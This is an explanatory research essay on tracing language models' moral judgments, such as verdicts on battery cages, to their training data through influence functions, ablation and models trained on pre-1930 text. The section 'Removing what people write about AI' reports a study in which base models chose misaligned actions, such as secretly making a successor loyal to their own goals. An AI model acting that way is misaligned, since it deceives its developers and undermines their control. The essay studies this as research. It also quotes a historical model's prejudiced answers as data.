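*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian's inverse by working backwards through training. Each training step changes the parameters slightly. For each step, MAGIC calculates how the weight of each text affected the next set of parameters, and how those parameters affected the final answer. Adding up these contributions gives the exact influence of a small change in a text's weight, whether or not training reached a minimum.

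When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the texts used to fine-tune a two-billion-parameter model, MAGIC's predictions of the effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the real results. Older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the removed sets grew larger. Each question also requires three to five times as much computing as training the model did, which is practical for a short fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a leading model.

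The effects of single texts are harder to predict. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that also follows the steps of training. On a fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters, the method's estimates correlated at only 0.28 with the true effects when training used large steps, and at 0.67 when it used very small ones.

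### Do influence functions find the right texts?

To test a tracing method, researchers need a case where they already know which texts are responsible for a model's behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases by retraining. For example, they trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without any sentences containing words like "himself".

A test item counted only if the full model gave a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself" and the model trained without the removed sentences did not. This check confirmed that those sentences had taught the full model the rule. The researchers then ranked texts by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one, so that a text would not score highly just for mentioning boys. For each influence method, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked texts came from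 the removed set.

They did this for four points of grammar and for facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows the best result from any of the three methods.

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten texts that contained it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% |
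| "The boy hurt himself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Up to 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was generally the weakest. BM25, a plain word search, beat all three on "himself", where its top ten texts were all correct, but did worse on most of the others.

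Many of the remaining texts in the top ten were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself". Others are harder to explain. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 19% of the top texts for a fact mentioned both of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

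These results are probably closer to the best the methods could do with moral judgments than to what they would usually do. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose things that a model plausibly learns from particular sentences and that a filter can pick out. Even so, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 facts to trace in one model and 261 in the other. A judgment about battery cages probably depends on a far wider range of texts, including many that a filter for "hen" or "cage" would miss.

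A high influence score also does not guarantee that removing a text would change a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated which fine-tuning examples most influenced whether four models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the models' behaviour as intended, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but they did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

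Tracing a judgment to its sources is difficult partly because researchers normally calculate a text's influence on a particular sentence, which favours texts with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates influence on a concept, represented as a pattern in the model's internal activity. The researchers tested this on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were bad, including one of objectionable opinions. After they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the model's answers were less malicious, and their method worked better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. For a judgment about hens, the concept could be disapproval of cruelty to animals, and an essay on bear-baiting might then score higher than a recipe that mentions free-range eggs.

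### Tracing a model's treatment of animal welfare

A volunteer group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians adds sourced information about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as supermarkets, restaurants and politicians. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used attribution to ask whether 125 of the group's edits could influence LLMs. The researchers disclose ties to animal-welfare organisations, and Gnauck is a member of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians.

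They first paired 36 edited sections with other sections from the same articles and ranked all 72 with TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B. The edited sections filled 68% of the top five places for questions such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?" and 52% for questions on other subjects, such as how many stores the company has, compared with 50% expected by chance. The result is modest because a section about animal welfare should be more relevant to the animal welfare questions than one about store locations. TrackStar also compared only these 72 sections, so the test could not show how much the edits mattered among the trillions of tokens in Llama's pretraining data.

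For a more direct test, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 118 edited sections and 118 unrelated passages from Wikipedia, then applied MAGIC. They did this five times, with the texts in a different order for each run. In every run, the ten texts that most influenced the model's answers to the animal-welfare questions were all edited sections. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten were edited sections. One section that reached the top ten in four of the five runs described a restaurant company's promise to stop using eggs from battery cages and a charity's criticism of its slow progress.

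The experiment shows that training on these sections changes how well a small model predicts text about animal welfare. The comparison passages were about other subjects, so the experiment does not show whether the volunteers' edits had an effect that other writing on animal welfare would not have had. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already influenced leading models, but they did not test those models and base the claim on an estimate of how much a larger dataset would dilute the effect.

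It is also unclear whether the model's values changed, despite the paper's subtitle, *How Wikipedia advocacy shapes LLM values*. To confirm the MAGIC results, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On animal-welfare text, the model scored 8.4 after training on the edited sections, compared with 11.9 before fine-tuning and 12.4 after training on the unrelated passages. But a model can learn to predict that a restaurant promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens without becoming more likely to say that cages are wrong.

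### When attribution is too noisy

In a follow-up study, *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) set out to find which features of writing about animals change a model's stance. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages. The passages in each pair cover the same subject but differ in one of ten features. In a pair about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, one passage mentions "cruelty" and a "moral duty" to free the animal, while the other mentions a "protocol" and the risk of contamination.

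The first estimates of each passage's influence came from MAGIC. As the dataset grew from 100 pairs to 1,000, the apparent effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed direction between versions. Two passages that differ in a single feature have almost the same gradient, so the random order of training can outweigh the difference between them. MAGIC had worked for the Wikipedia edits because they were on a completely different subject from the passages in the comparison.

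Perplexity also seemed to show strong effects for moral vocabulary and for hedging (words such as "may" and "possibly"), but these effects almost vanished when both passages in a pair used much the same animal-welfare words. The model had become more familiar with the vocabulary without changing its stance. This could also explain the lower perplexity in the Wikipedia study.

Brazilek and Dunn then measured behaviour instead. They wrote 50 questions with two possible answers each, one favouring animal welfare and the other acknowledging the concern but reaching a different conclusion. The two answers shared nearly all their animal-welfare vocabulary. A model's preference score was the average difference in log-probability per token between the two answers. For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on 100 passages that had the feature and another on the 100 matching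 passages that lacked it, and repeated this five times.

| Feature of the training passages | Effect on preference score, Llama 3.2 1B | Effect on preference score, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Nine of the ten features had a statistically significant effect on Llama, and six did on Mistral. Using the first or third person made no clear difference to either model. In general, passages that took a position strengthened a model's preference for animal welfare more than those that only described a scene. If the same is true of pretraining, which the study did not test, essays that call battery cages cruel may affect a model's verdict more than reports of what happens inside them. The model's agreement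 with people who have read those essays would then be closer to copying than to reasoning from the same facts.

The study does not explain where the models' views came from. Before any fine-tuning, both models gave a higher probability to the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama started with a score of 0.774, and most of the fine-tuning lowered it. Brazilek and Dunn identified some kinds of writing that can strengthen or weaken an existing preference, but judging whether a model's view is independent requires knowing what created that preference.

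### What a list of influential texts leaves out

Even a perfect list of the texts behind a model's verdict wouldn't show what influenced the person who agrees with it. The woman who condemned battery cages before asking an LLM has no record of everything that shaped her view, and no formula can calculate what she would have thought without a particular article. If the list shows that the model relied heavily on a philosopher she has never read, she may still have got the philosopher's argument from a newspaper column or a friend. And even if she and the model did draw on the same texts, their two verdicts together could still be better evidence than one.

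The list would be more informative if an investigator sorted it into texts that state the verdict and texts that supply only indirect evidence for it. If the model relied mostly on indirect evidence, its verdict could give new information to a person who had not worked through that evidence. This sorting would require influence scores that are accurate for groups of texts, and the results so far do not justify much confidence in such scores.

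Outsiders can't produce such a list for the models that most people use. Liu and colleagues point out that the training data of modern LLMs is often proprietary. OLMoTrace would work on any model whose developer has the full data, so a company could run the search and publish the results, but readers would have to trust its account. Researchers can study an open model instead, but that shows only how that model came to its views. And where developers train one model on text from another, as Anthropic says it does, tracing an answer may lead to the other model's output and not to the human writing behind it.

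Moral judgments are also hard to trace because the influence on them is probably spread over a huge number of texts. If 10,000 pages contributed equally to a model's judgment on battery cages, the top ten would account for only 0.1% of the influence. Scoring texts individually can also miss their combined effect. If either of two essays would be enough to produce the judgment, removing just one wouldn't change it, so both may get a score near zero.

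Suppose the training data in the example with four texts held 1,000 copies of each. Removing one copy of the text on veal crates would lower the rating for battery cages by about 0.0008. Adding up the estimates for all 1,000 copies gives a drop of 0.8, but removing them all and retraining gives a drop of 1.33. Researchers therefore have to remove a whole class of texts and retrain the model to learn what that class contributes.

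## What can be learned by removing moral texts and retraining the model?

Researchers can retrain an LLM without any text that condemns battery cages and check whether it still condemns them. If it does, it cannot have copied that judgment from such a text. If it stops, it probably learned the judgment from the removed texts.

A training-data ablation has six steps:

1. The researchers define the class of texts to remove.
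2. They build a filter to find these texts and check by hand how many it misses.
3. They remove the texts and fill the gap with other text, so that the amount of training data stays the same.
4. They train one model on the full data and one on the filtered data, with the same design and starting parameters.
5. They train a control model on data that has lost the same amount of unrelated text.
6. They put the same questions to all three models.

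The control matters because losing any text can make a model worse. Suppose a model matches human verdicts on 90% of questions with the full data, 70% without the class of texts, and 87% without the unrelated text. The class then accounts for 17 of the 20 lost percentage points.

### Grammar without examples

Linguists have used ablation to study how models learn grammar, where researchers know the right answers. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their filter found 2,448 of these phrases in a training text of about 100 million words. They removed the sentences containing them, repeated other sentences to keep the text the same length, and trained new models on it.

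Each test item had one correct phrase and four corrupted ones, such as "a five beautiful days". A model passed an item only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four, which would happen 6.25% of the time by chance (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of items, and models trained without the phrases still passed 47%.

The models seem to have learned the rule from more common phrases in which a plural acts as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". When Misra and Mahowald removed those as well, the models gave the rare construction a lower probability. Removing a larger amount of random text had less effect.

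They also trained models on text that replaced the real word order with one English forbids ("five beautiful a days"). These models passed only 37% of test items on the forbidden order, although they had seen it many times. Models learned a rule that fits the rest of the language more easily without examples than they learned an arbitrary rule from many examples.

A filter that misses some examples could produce the same result. In a final check by hand, Misra and Mahowald's filter found 17 of 18 examples. To test whether a few hundred missed phrases would matter, they put 300 scrambled phrases into the training text, and the models' scores hardly changed.

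In 2024, Patil and colleagues removed the direct examples of 15 grammar rules from Wikipedia text and trained models on the rest. The models mostly still learned the rules, so the remaining text must have contained indirect evidence, but the study did not identify which sentences supplied it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to look for them. For each rule, Dai and colleagues ranked every training sentence by its influence, set aside the direct examples, and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the text. They then retrained without those sentences.

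Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 rules and from each of five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that only shared words with the test items lowered accuracy less. One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which helps with the choice between "themselves" and "itself" even though it lacks the more complicated structure of the test items.

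Direct examples made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any rule, and the median was under 6%. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so some of the evidence counted as indirect may be direct examples that the filter missed. The largest drops also tended to come from rules that the models had barely learned.

Language models can learn a rare construction such as "a beautiful five days" from related phrases such as "a few days", even when every example of the construction is removed from their training data. If they learn morals the same way, many verdicts would survive the loss of the texts that state them. For example, a model could learn that battery cages are cruel from laws against neglecting livestock, without seeing a web page that says so. Moral judgments are harder to filter out than the construction, though, because they have no fixed pattern like an adjective,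 a number and a noun in a certain order.

### Removing what people write about AI

The closest completed test on values concerns how AI systems should behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make worse choices as AI assistants because their training text describes AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using lists of terms to filter out general discussion of AI and hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They replaced the flagged text, 9.3% of the pretraining text, by repeating documents that had passed the filter.

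They then gave the base models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad ("misaligned") action.

| Training text | Questions drawn from articles | Questions drawn from textbooks |
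|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the text, but the ones about good behaviour had a larger effect than removing 9.3% of it. The added documents described situations like those in the article questions, but not like those in the textbook questions.

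The filtered model was not guessing on these questions, because guessing would give 50%. Its answers on separate personality tests were closer to chance, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. On the two-action questions, it may have made better choices by relying on what people write about honesty and loyalty between people. That writing was still in the training data, because Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI, not moral text in general. Their experiment shows that discussion of a subject can change a model's choices on that subject, but it cannot show where the model learned that deceiving people is wrong.

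All the models then received the same post-training, which reduced the differences between them but did not eliminate them. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added documents about good behaviour chose the bad action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with added documents about bad behaviour did better than the unfiltered model after post-training, although it had done worse before. The effect of an ablation on a base model may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the finished chatbot.

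Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. Tice and colleagues did not have the computing budget to repeat the runs from different random starting points, so chance could account for part of the 14-point difference on the article questions. The filter lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48.

No one appears to have published a similar experiment that removes moral judgments in general and trains a model from scratch.

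### Moral learning without moral labels

Questioning a base model, which has not been trained on a developer's principles or a rater's preferences, takes less compute than retraining. Its judgments would still come from people, because a model learns moral distinctions from human text during pretraining. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) found a pattern in the internal activity of BERT, an early model from Google, that could be used to score phrases from −1 (against moral norms) to 1 (in line with them).

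*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested seven newer base models on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In all 35 combinations of model and concern, the model's internal activity differed between text about the concern and a baseline about social conventions. The weakest differences were slight, comparable to picking the right one of two posts just over 55% of the time. These patterns existed before post-training, which strengthened the one for care in a Llama model and weakened all five in a Qwen model.

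The patterns also affect models' answers. When the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened the patterns, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion in 68 of 70 cases across base and post-trained models. Finer distinctions are harder to find in models' internal activity. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), a simple statistical readout of that activity recovered at most 26% of the variation in how people had sorted material into ten moral categories.

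Models learn some moral distinctions very early in pretraining. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined 37 saved versions of a small OLMo model from its first 36,000 training steps. After 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, the model's internal activity already distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". After about 5,000 steps, it began to distinguish a lie told to protect a brother from a lie told to humiliate him, where the moral difference depends on how mild words combine. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the arrangement of six moral concepts in the same model formed between steps 2,000 and 5,000.

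A model this early in training has processed about a thousandth of the text it will eventually be trained on. It probably learned the moral force of "betrayed" from the words that appear around it in ordinary stories and news, and a filter for ethical arguments would leave those texts in place.

Base models can also sort moral statements without any human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used a method that starts by giving a few statements random true or false labels. It then labels more statements and revises earlier labels, looking for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. On 2,024 statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", the labels from each of the four models matched the human ones at least 81% of the time.

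On everyday items from ETHICS, the set that Machidon also used, the method raised the accuracy of a Mistral base model from 67% to 96%. On items about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 49% to 60%. Both sets were public before developers trained these models, so the pretraining text may have included some of the items and their human labels. Even if it didn't, the method withholds labels only at the last stage. By then the model has already been trained on what millions of people wrote about quitting jobs, which is why its labels can match theirs.

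Training an existing model a little further, with or without moral text, also comes too late to show what moral text contributes. Researchers have to remove that text before pretraining begins. Reblitz-Richardson tried further training with moral stories, with bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong" and with text unrelated to morality. Afterwards, a readout could detect moral distinctions with nearly the same peak accuracy in all three cases (0.74, 0.75 and 0.75).

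### An experiment on one practice

Removing judgments of one practice is easier than removing all moral text. Battery cages are a good choice because people use a small set of terms for them. A filter could collect every document that mentions caged hens, battery farming or cage-free eggs. A classifier could then separate documents that contain judgments of the practice from those that only describe it, and people could check a sample of both.

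The filter also has to remove verdicts in favour of the cages. If it removed only condemnations, the model would learn from whatever egg producers had written in their own defence. Descriptions of the cages should stay, or the model might fail to interpret questions about them. Many documents contain both descriptions and verdicts, such as an article on egg prices with one sentence that calls the cages cruel. Cutting only that sentence may leave other slanted passages in place, while dropping the whole article also removes its facts.

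The filter will miss some verdicts. If 200,000 documents contain verdicts on battery cages and the filter finds 99% of them, 2,000 remain. The researchers can test whether 2,000 documents are enough to teach a verdict by adapting Misra and Mahowald's check. They would add to the training text 2,000 invented documents condemning something arbitrary, such as stacking hay bales in threes. If the model then condemned stacking bales in threes, it could also have learned its verdict on battery cages from the documents the filter missed. These checks need not each take a separate training run, since *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) presents a way to do many controlled pretraining experiments in a single run.

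The experiment would be more informative if the researchers also removed judgments about how people treat other animals from some models' training texts. Suppose they train five models and ask each a question about battery cages, worded 100 ways, always with two possible answers. The figures below are invented.

| Texts removed | Wordings for which the model condemns battery cages |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
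| Unrelated text (control) | 91% |
| Judgments of battery cages | 80% |
| Judgments of other treatment of animals | 84% |
| Both kinds of judgment | 55% |

Compared with the control, removing the judgments of battery cages causes a drop of 11 percentage points, and removing the other judgments causes a drop of 7. Removing both causes a drop of 36, twice the sum of the separate effects, because each kind of text can partly make up for the loss of the other. Removing only the judgments of battery cages would therefore make writing about animals seem much less important than it was.

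The researchers should question the base models first. If they also want to know about finished chatbots, they have to filter the post-training examples and principles in the same way. Otherwise, raters who prefer answers that are kind to animals could reintroduce the verdict that the filtering removed.

### If the judgment disappears, weakens or survives

If the judgment disappears after retraining, the model may have depended on texts that state it, or it may no longer understand the question. Asking factual questions about hen housing and describing the cage in detail in the prompt would help to tell which. If the model answers the factual questions correctly and still condemns beating a dog, but gives no consistent verdict on the cages, its original verdict probably came from people who had already reached it. In agreeing with the woman who read about egg farming, the original model would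 then have been repeating their opinion. That could still be useful to her if they had reached it independently of her and the writers she had read.

A judgment that weakens after retraining probably had support from both direct and indirect evidence, though documents missed in the removal could also explain what remains of it. A fall from 92% to 80% of wordings may reflect a much larger change in the model's answer probabilities, because a model that was very sure can lose much of its confidence before its answer changes. Researchers should therefore record the probability the model assigns to each answer as well as which answer it prefers.

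If the judgment survives and the filter was good, the model did not need anyone to tell it that battery cages are wrong. That still does not make the judgment independent of human opinion, because the rest of the text contains plenty of indirect evidence:

- Laws against causing animals unnecessary suffering do not have to mention hens. A model that can connect them with a veterinary report on bone fractures has most of what it needs.
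- In Anna Sewell's novel *Black Beauty*, a horse describes the pain of a harness that forces its head up for the sake of fashion. A reader can take from it that an animal's pain matters more than an owner's convenience.
- Words such as "cramped" and "confined" carry disapproval from all the other places where people use them. An otherwise neutral description of a hen house can bring that disapproval along.

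In this case the woman and the model may have reached the same conclusion separately from much the same premises. Their agreement, like that of two people who rely on the same studies, would suggest that she applied the premises correctly, but not that the premises were right.

Factual writing might even be enough to change a model's values. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes training documents, each traceable to a real research paper, that shifted models' concern for the welfare of people, nature and AI without stating the values directly. The documents' creators compared the results with those of training on the same amount of neutral text, so extra training alone would not explain the shift. But they chose the papers and how to frame them, and a choice of facts can express a moral view. Brazilek and Dunn's results also give reason for doubt, since passages that took a position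 on animals generally affected models more than passages that only described a scene.

### Where does moral language end?

Someone who wanted to rule out indirect evidence would have to remove judgments of farming, then of animals, then of harm in general. It is hard to see where to stop, because factual texts can also reflect moral judgments. The European Union requires that cages give each hen at least 750 square centimetres. The rule contains no moral vocabulary, but lawmakers wrote it because they thought less space was unacceptable. "Murder" means roughly wrongful killing, so even a plain report of a murder trial contains a moral judgment.

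Models do not seem to separate moral judgments sharply from other normative judgments either. Liga and Yu (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied which internal components of 14 models affect how they complete sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The components that changed moral answers were part of a circuit that the models also used for every other type of normative judgment tested. These components accounted for the same share of the effect for moral and other normative judgments (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). When the prompts left out the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90.

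The models did encode some information about which standard applied. In seven of the eight models tested, erasing that information weakened moral verdicts more than other verdicts, but only by a few per cent. If moral judgment relies mostly on the same mechanisms as other judgments of conduct, a model trained without moral text might still develop those mechanisms from text about etiquette or legal procedure.

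A 2023 proposal to study consciousness in AI, *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, faced the same difficulty. It suggested removing training text that might lead a model merely to imitate human claims about inner experience. Because the boundary is unclear, it recommended removing too much rather than too little. It acknowledged that a large fraction of human writing touches on the relevant concepts, that the resulting model would probably be worse overall, and that the model might still describe consciousness in a roundabout way.

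A strict moral filter would remove most fiction, history, law, religion and news. A model trained on the remaining manuals, tables and chemistry papers might not be able to follow a question about right and wrong. If so, its failure to condemn battery cages would not be evidence about how other models came to condemn them.

Experiments on harmful text also suggest that values are harder to filter out than facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering out text about biological threats durably kept that knowledge out of a model, but similar filtering did not seem to give lasting protection against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity. They produced more toxic text at first, but this was easier to correct afterwards. Removing the writings of people who defend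 cruelty could leave a model worse at recognising cruelty.

### Size and cost

Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their results. This took only about 5,700 GPU-hours, or 21 per model, because each model had just 67 million parameters. A single run at the scale used by Tice and colleagues takes almost a thousand times as many GPU-hours. Training the five models in the table at that scale, from three starting points each, would take 15 runs and 300,000 GPU-hours, and the models would still be far smaller and less capable than the ones people ask for moral advice.

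A design using less compute could cover many practices with two models. The researchers would choose 20 practices, such as foxhunting, payday lending and keeping hens in battery cages. They would remove judgments of ten practices from the first model's training text and judgments of the other ten from the second's. Each model would then serve as the control for the practices whose judgments remained in its training text. Closely related practices would have to go in the same group of ten, or judgments of veal crates could make up for the missing judgments of battery cages. This would take about 40,000 GPU-hours, and an average over 20 practices would depend less on chance than a single result.

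Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, but also that the most influential texts for larger models share fewer words with the question. A larger model may therefore be better at working out a verdict from texts that don't closely resemble the question, so removing moral texts could eliminate a judgment from a small model but not from a large one.

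Filtering by date would avoid much of the trouble of defining moral texts, because it is usually easier to tell when someone wrote a text than whether it makes a moral judgment.

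## What do models trained only on old texts show?

A historical model is an LLM trained only on text from before a chosen date. Training one ablates the data by date instead of by topic. If the text ends in 1930, the model cannot have copied a verdict first published in 1975, whatever its wording.

Historical models also avoid the timing problem with surveys. Almost nobody alive today wrote any of the text such a model was trained on, and few people have ever used one. If the woman who read about egg farming condemns battery cages and a model with a 1930 cutoff produces the same judgment, it is very unlikely that either judgment came from the other, though both may have come from older writing.

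### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released one of the largest historical models, which they describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They set the cutoff for the training text at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works published up to then.

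They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a large collection of recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computing as talkie. The twin differs from talkie mainly in its training text, whereas comparing talkie with an ordinary chatbot would mix up the effect of old text with the effects of size, computing and post-training. The two did about equally well on basic language and number tasks, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

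Other researchers have chosen different dates and languages. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model trained mostly on books in Harvard's libraries. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small models trained on old Polish periodicals and books, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes one trained on Classical Chinese.

| Model | Text | Amount of text | Parameters |
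|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English, to 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion tokens | 47 to 349 million |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, before 1840 | 1.3 billion characters | 983 million |

The creators of these three other models mainly tested language and knowledge of events, not moral judgment. But Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements.

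### Twelve contested questions

The most direct comparison of old and modern verdicts comes from Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*. Their main interest was how talking to a historical model affects people. In an experiment with 240 participants, a session with talkie lowered people's opinion of how much their predecessors a century ago valued kindness and honesty, and did so more than a session with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To run it, they needed moral questions that both models could answer, which they chose in four steps:

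1. They collected about 420 survey questions, including Gallup polls from the 1930s to the 1960s.
2. They added 44 from the General Social Survey by ranking its questions on how far public opinion had moved and taking the one that had moved most in each subject category.
3. They dropped questions that a model from 1930 could not understand and questions that asked for a fact or a prediction. From the 41 that remained they picked 12, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.
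4. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is".

The 12 subjects included contraception, the death penalty, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, same-sex relations and paid work for married women. Each model completed each sentence 25 times, first with a one-word judgment and then with a reason. The researchers treated the side a model chose most often as its verdict. One of talkie's answers was that spanking is justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse." Another was against interracial marriage because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage."

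The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. Yakura and colleagues point out that the questions sample contested positions, not moral topics in general. Choosing questions on which the public has changed its mind makes an old model and a new one likely to disagree. If questions like these made up a fifth of all moral questions, and the models agreed on all the rest, they would agree 83% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 2/12).

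The procedure also forced some of the disagreement. In 94 of its first 300 answers, GPT-5.5 gave a verdict about the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers made it choose between two values. GPT-5.5 could then be counted as disagreeing with talkie on questions where it had first taken no side. Repeated answers on euthanasia and spanking fell on both sides, so the majority verdicts on those two topics are less meaningful.

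As a check, Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts on the eight Gallup questions with the majority view in the oldest available poll. They matched on five. Coin tosses would produce at least five matches 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie reflects the public opinion of its day. One of the three mismatches was on abortion, where the 1962 poll asked about a specific case but talkie's sentence was general. Excluding that question leaves five matches out of seven, and coin tosses would produce at least that many 23% of the time.

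The polls are also later than talkie's training text. Gallup began asking such questions in the mid-1930s, and some of the eight may date from decades after talkie's cutoff. A mismatch could mean that talkie's answers were ahead of opinion when the text was written, but it could also mean that talkie learned a Victorian view that the public had abandoned by the time of the poll.

### What a reversed verdict implies

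If a model trained on old text approves of a practice and a model trained on modern text condemns it, the natural explanation is that each model's judgment came from its training text. This weakens the case for treating the modern model's judgment as independent evidence about the practice. The modern model agrees with a person who condemns the practice today, just as a model trained in 1930 would have agreed with a person who approved of it then.

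A modern model's verdict can depend on its training text and still be right. A medical model trained only on text up to 1930 could not recommend penicillin for infections, but that is no reason to doubt modern doctors. Text written since 1930 includes decades of research on children who were spanked, and the published testimony of many people whom earlier laws kept from marrying. A reversal between the old and modern models' verdicts shows that the later text made a difference, but not whether it added evidence or only reflected a change in fashion.

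The 10 reversals can't establish even that much, because GPT-5.5 and talkie differ in more than their training text. GPT-5.5 is far more capable, and OpenAI post-trained it to behave as a modern assistant. Some of the reversals might come from OpenAI's principles and ratings rather than from the training text.

### A modern verdict from old text

A historical model would be more informative if it reached a modern judgment that most people of its period rejected. Suppose a model that reproduces the prevailing opinion in its text dissents from that opinion 5% of the time, by chance, and a model that works out verdicts from general principles dissents 40% of the time. A dissenting verdict is then eight times as probable from the model that works from principles (0.40/0.05), while a conforming verdict is only about 1.6 times as probable from the model that reproduces opinion (0.95/0.60). These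 figures are invented, but a dissenting verdict will be the stronger evidence whenever models that reproduce opinion rarely dissent.

Writers who changed the public's mind after 1930 could not have supplied such a verdict, but earlier dissenters could have. Jeremy Bentham argued in the 18th century that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, and John Stuart Mill attacked the legal subjection of wives in 1869. Both would be easy to find in a large collection of old books. A historical model that takes a modern view of marriage may therefore be repeating Mill. To find out, a researcher would need to remove such writers from the training data and retrain the model.

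Asking about a practice that hardly anyone had yet judged avoids much of this difficulty. Battery cages are a good candidate. Farmers adopted them widely only after 1930, so talkie's training text should contain few opinions about the cages, without anyone having to filter them out. An investigator could describe a cage to talkie and ask whether keeping a hen in it is acceptable. If talkie condemned the cage, it would probably be drawing on general writing about cruelty, such as *Black Beauty* and the reports of animal-protection societies.

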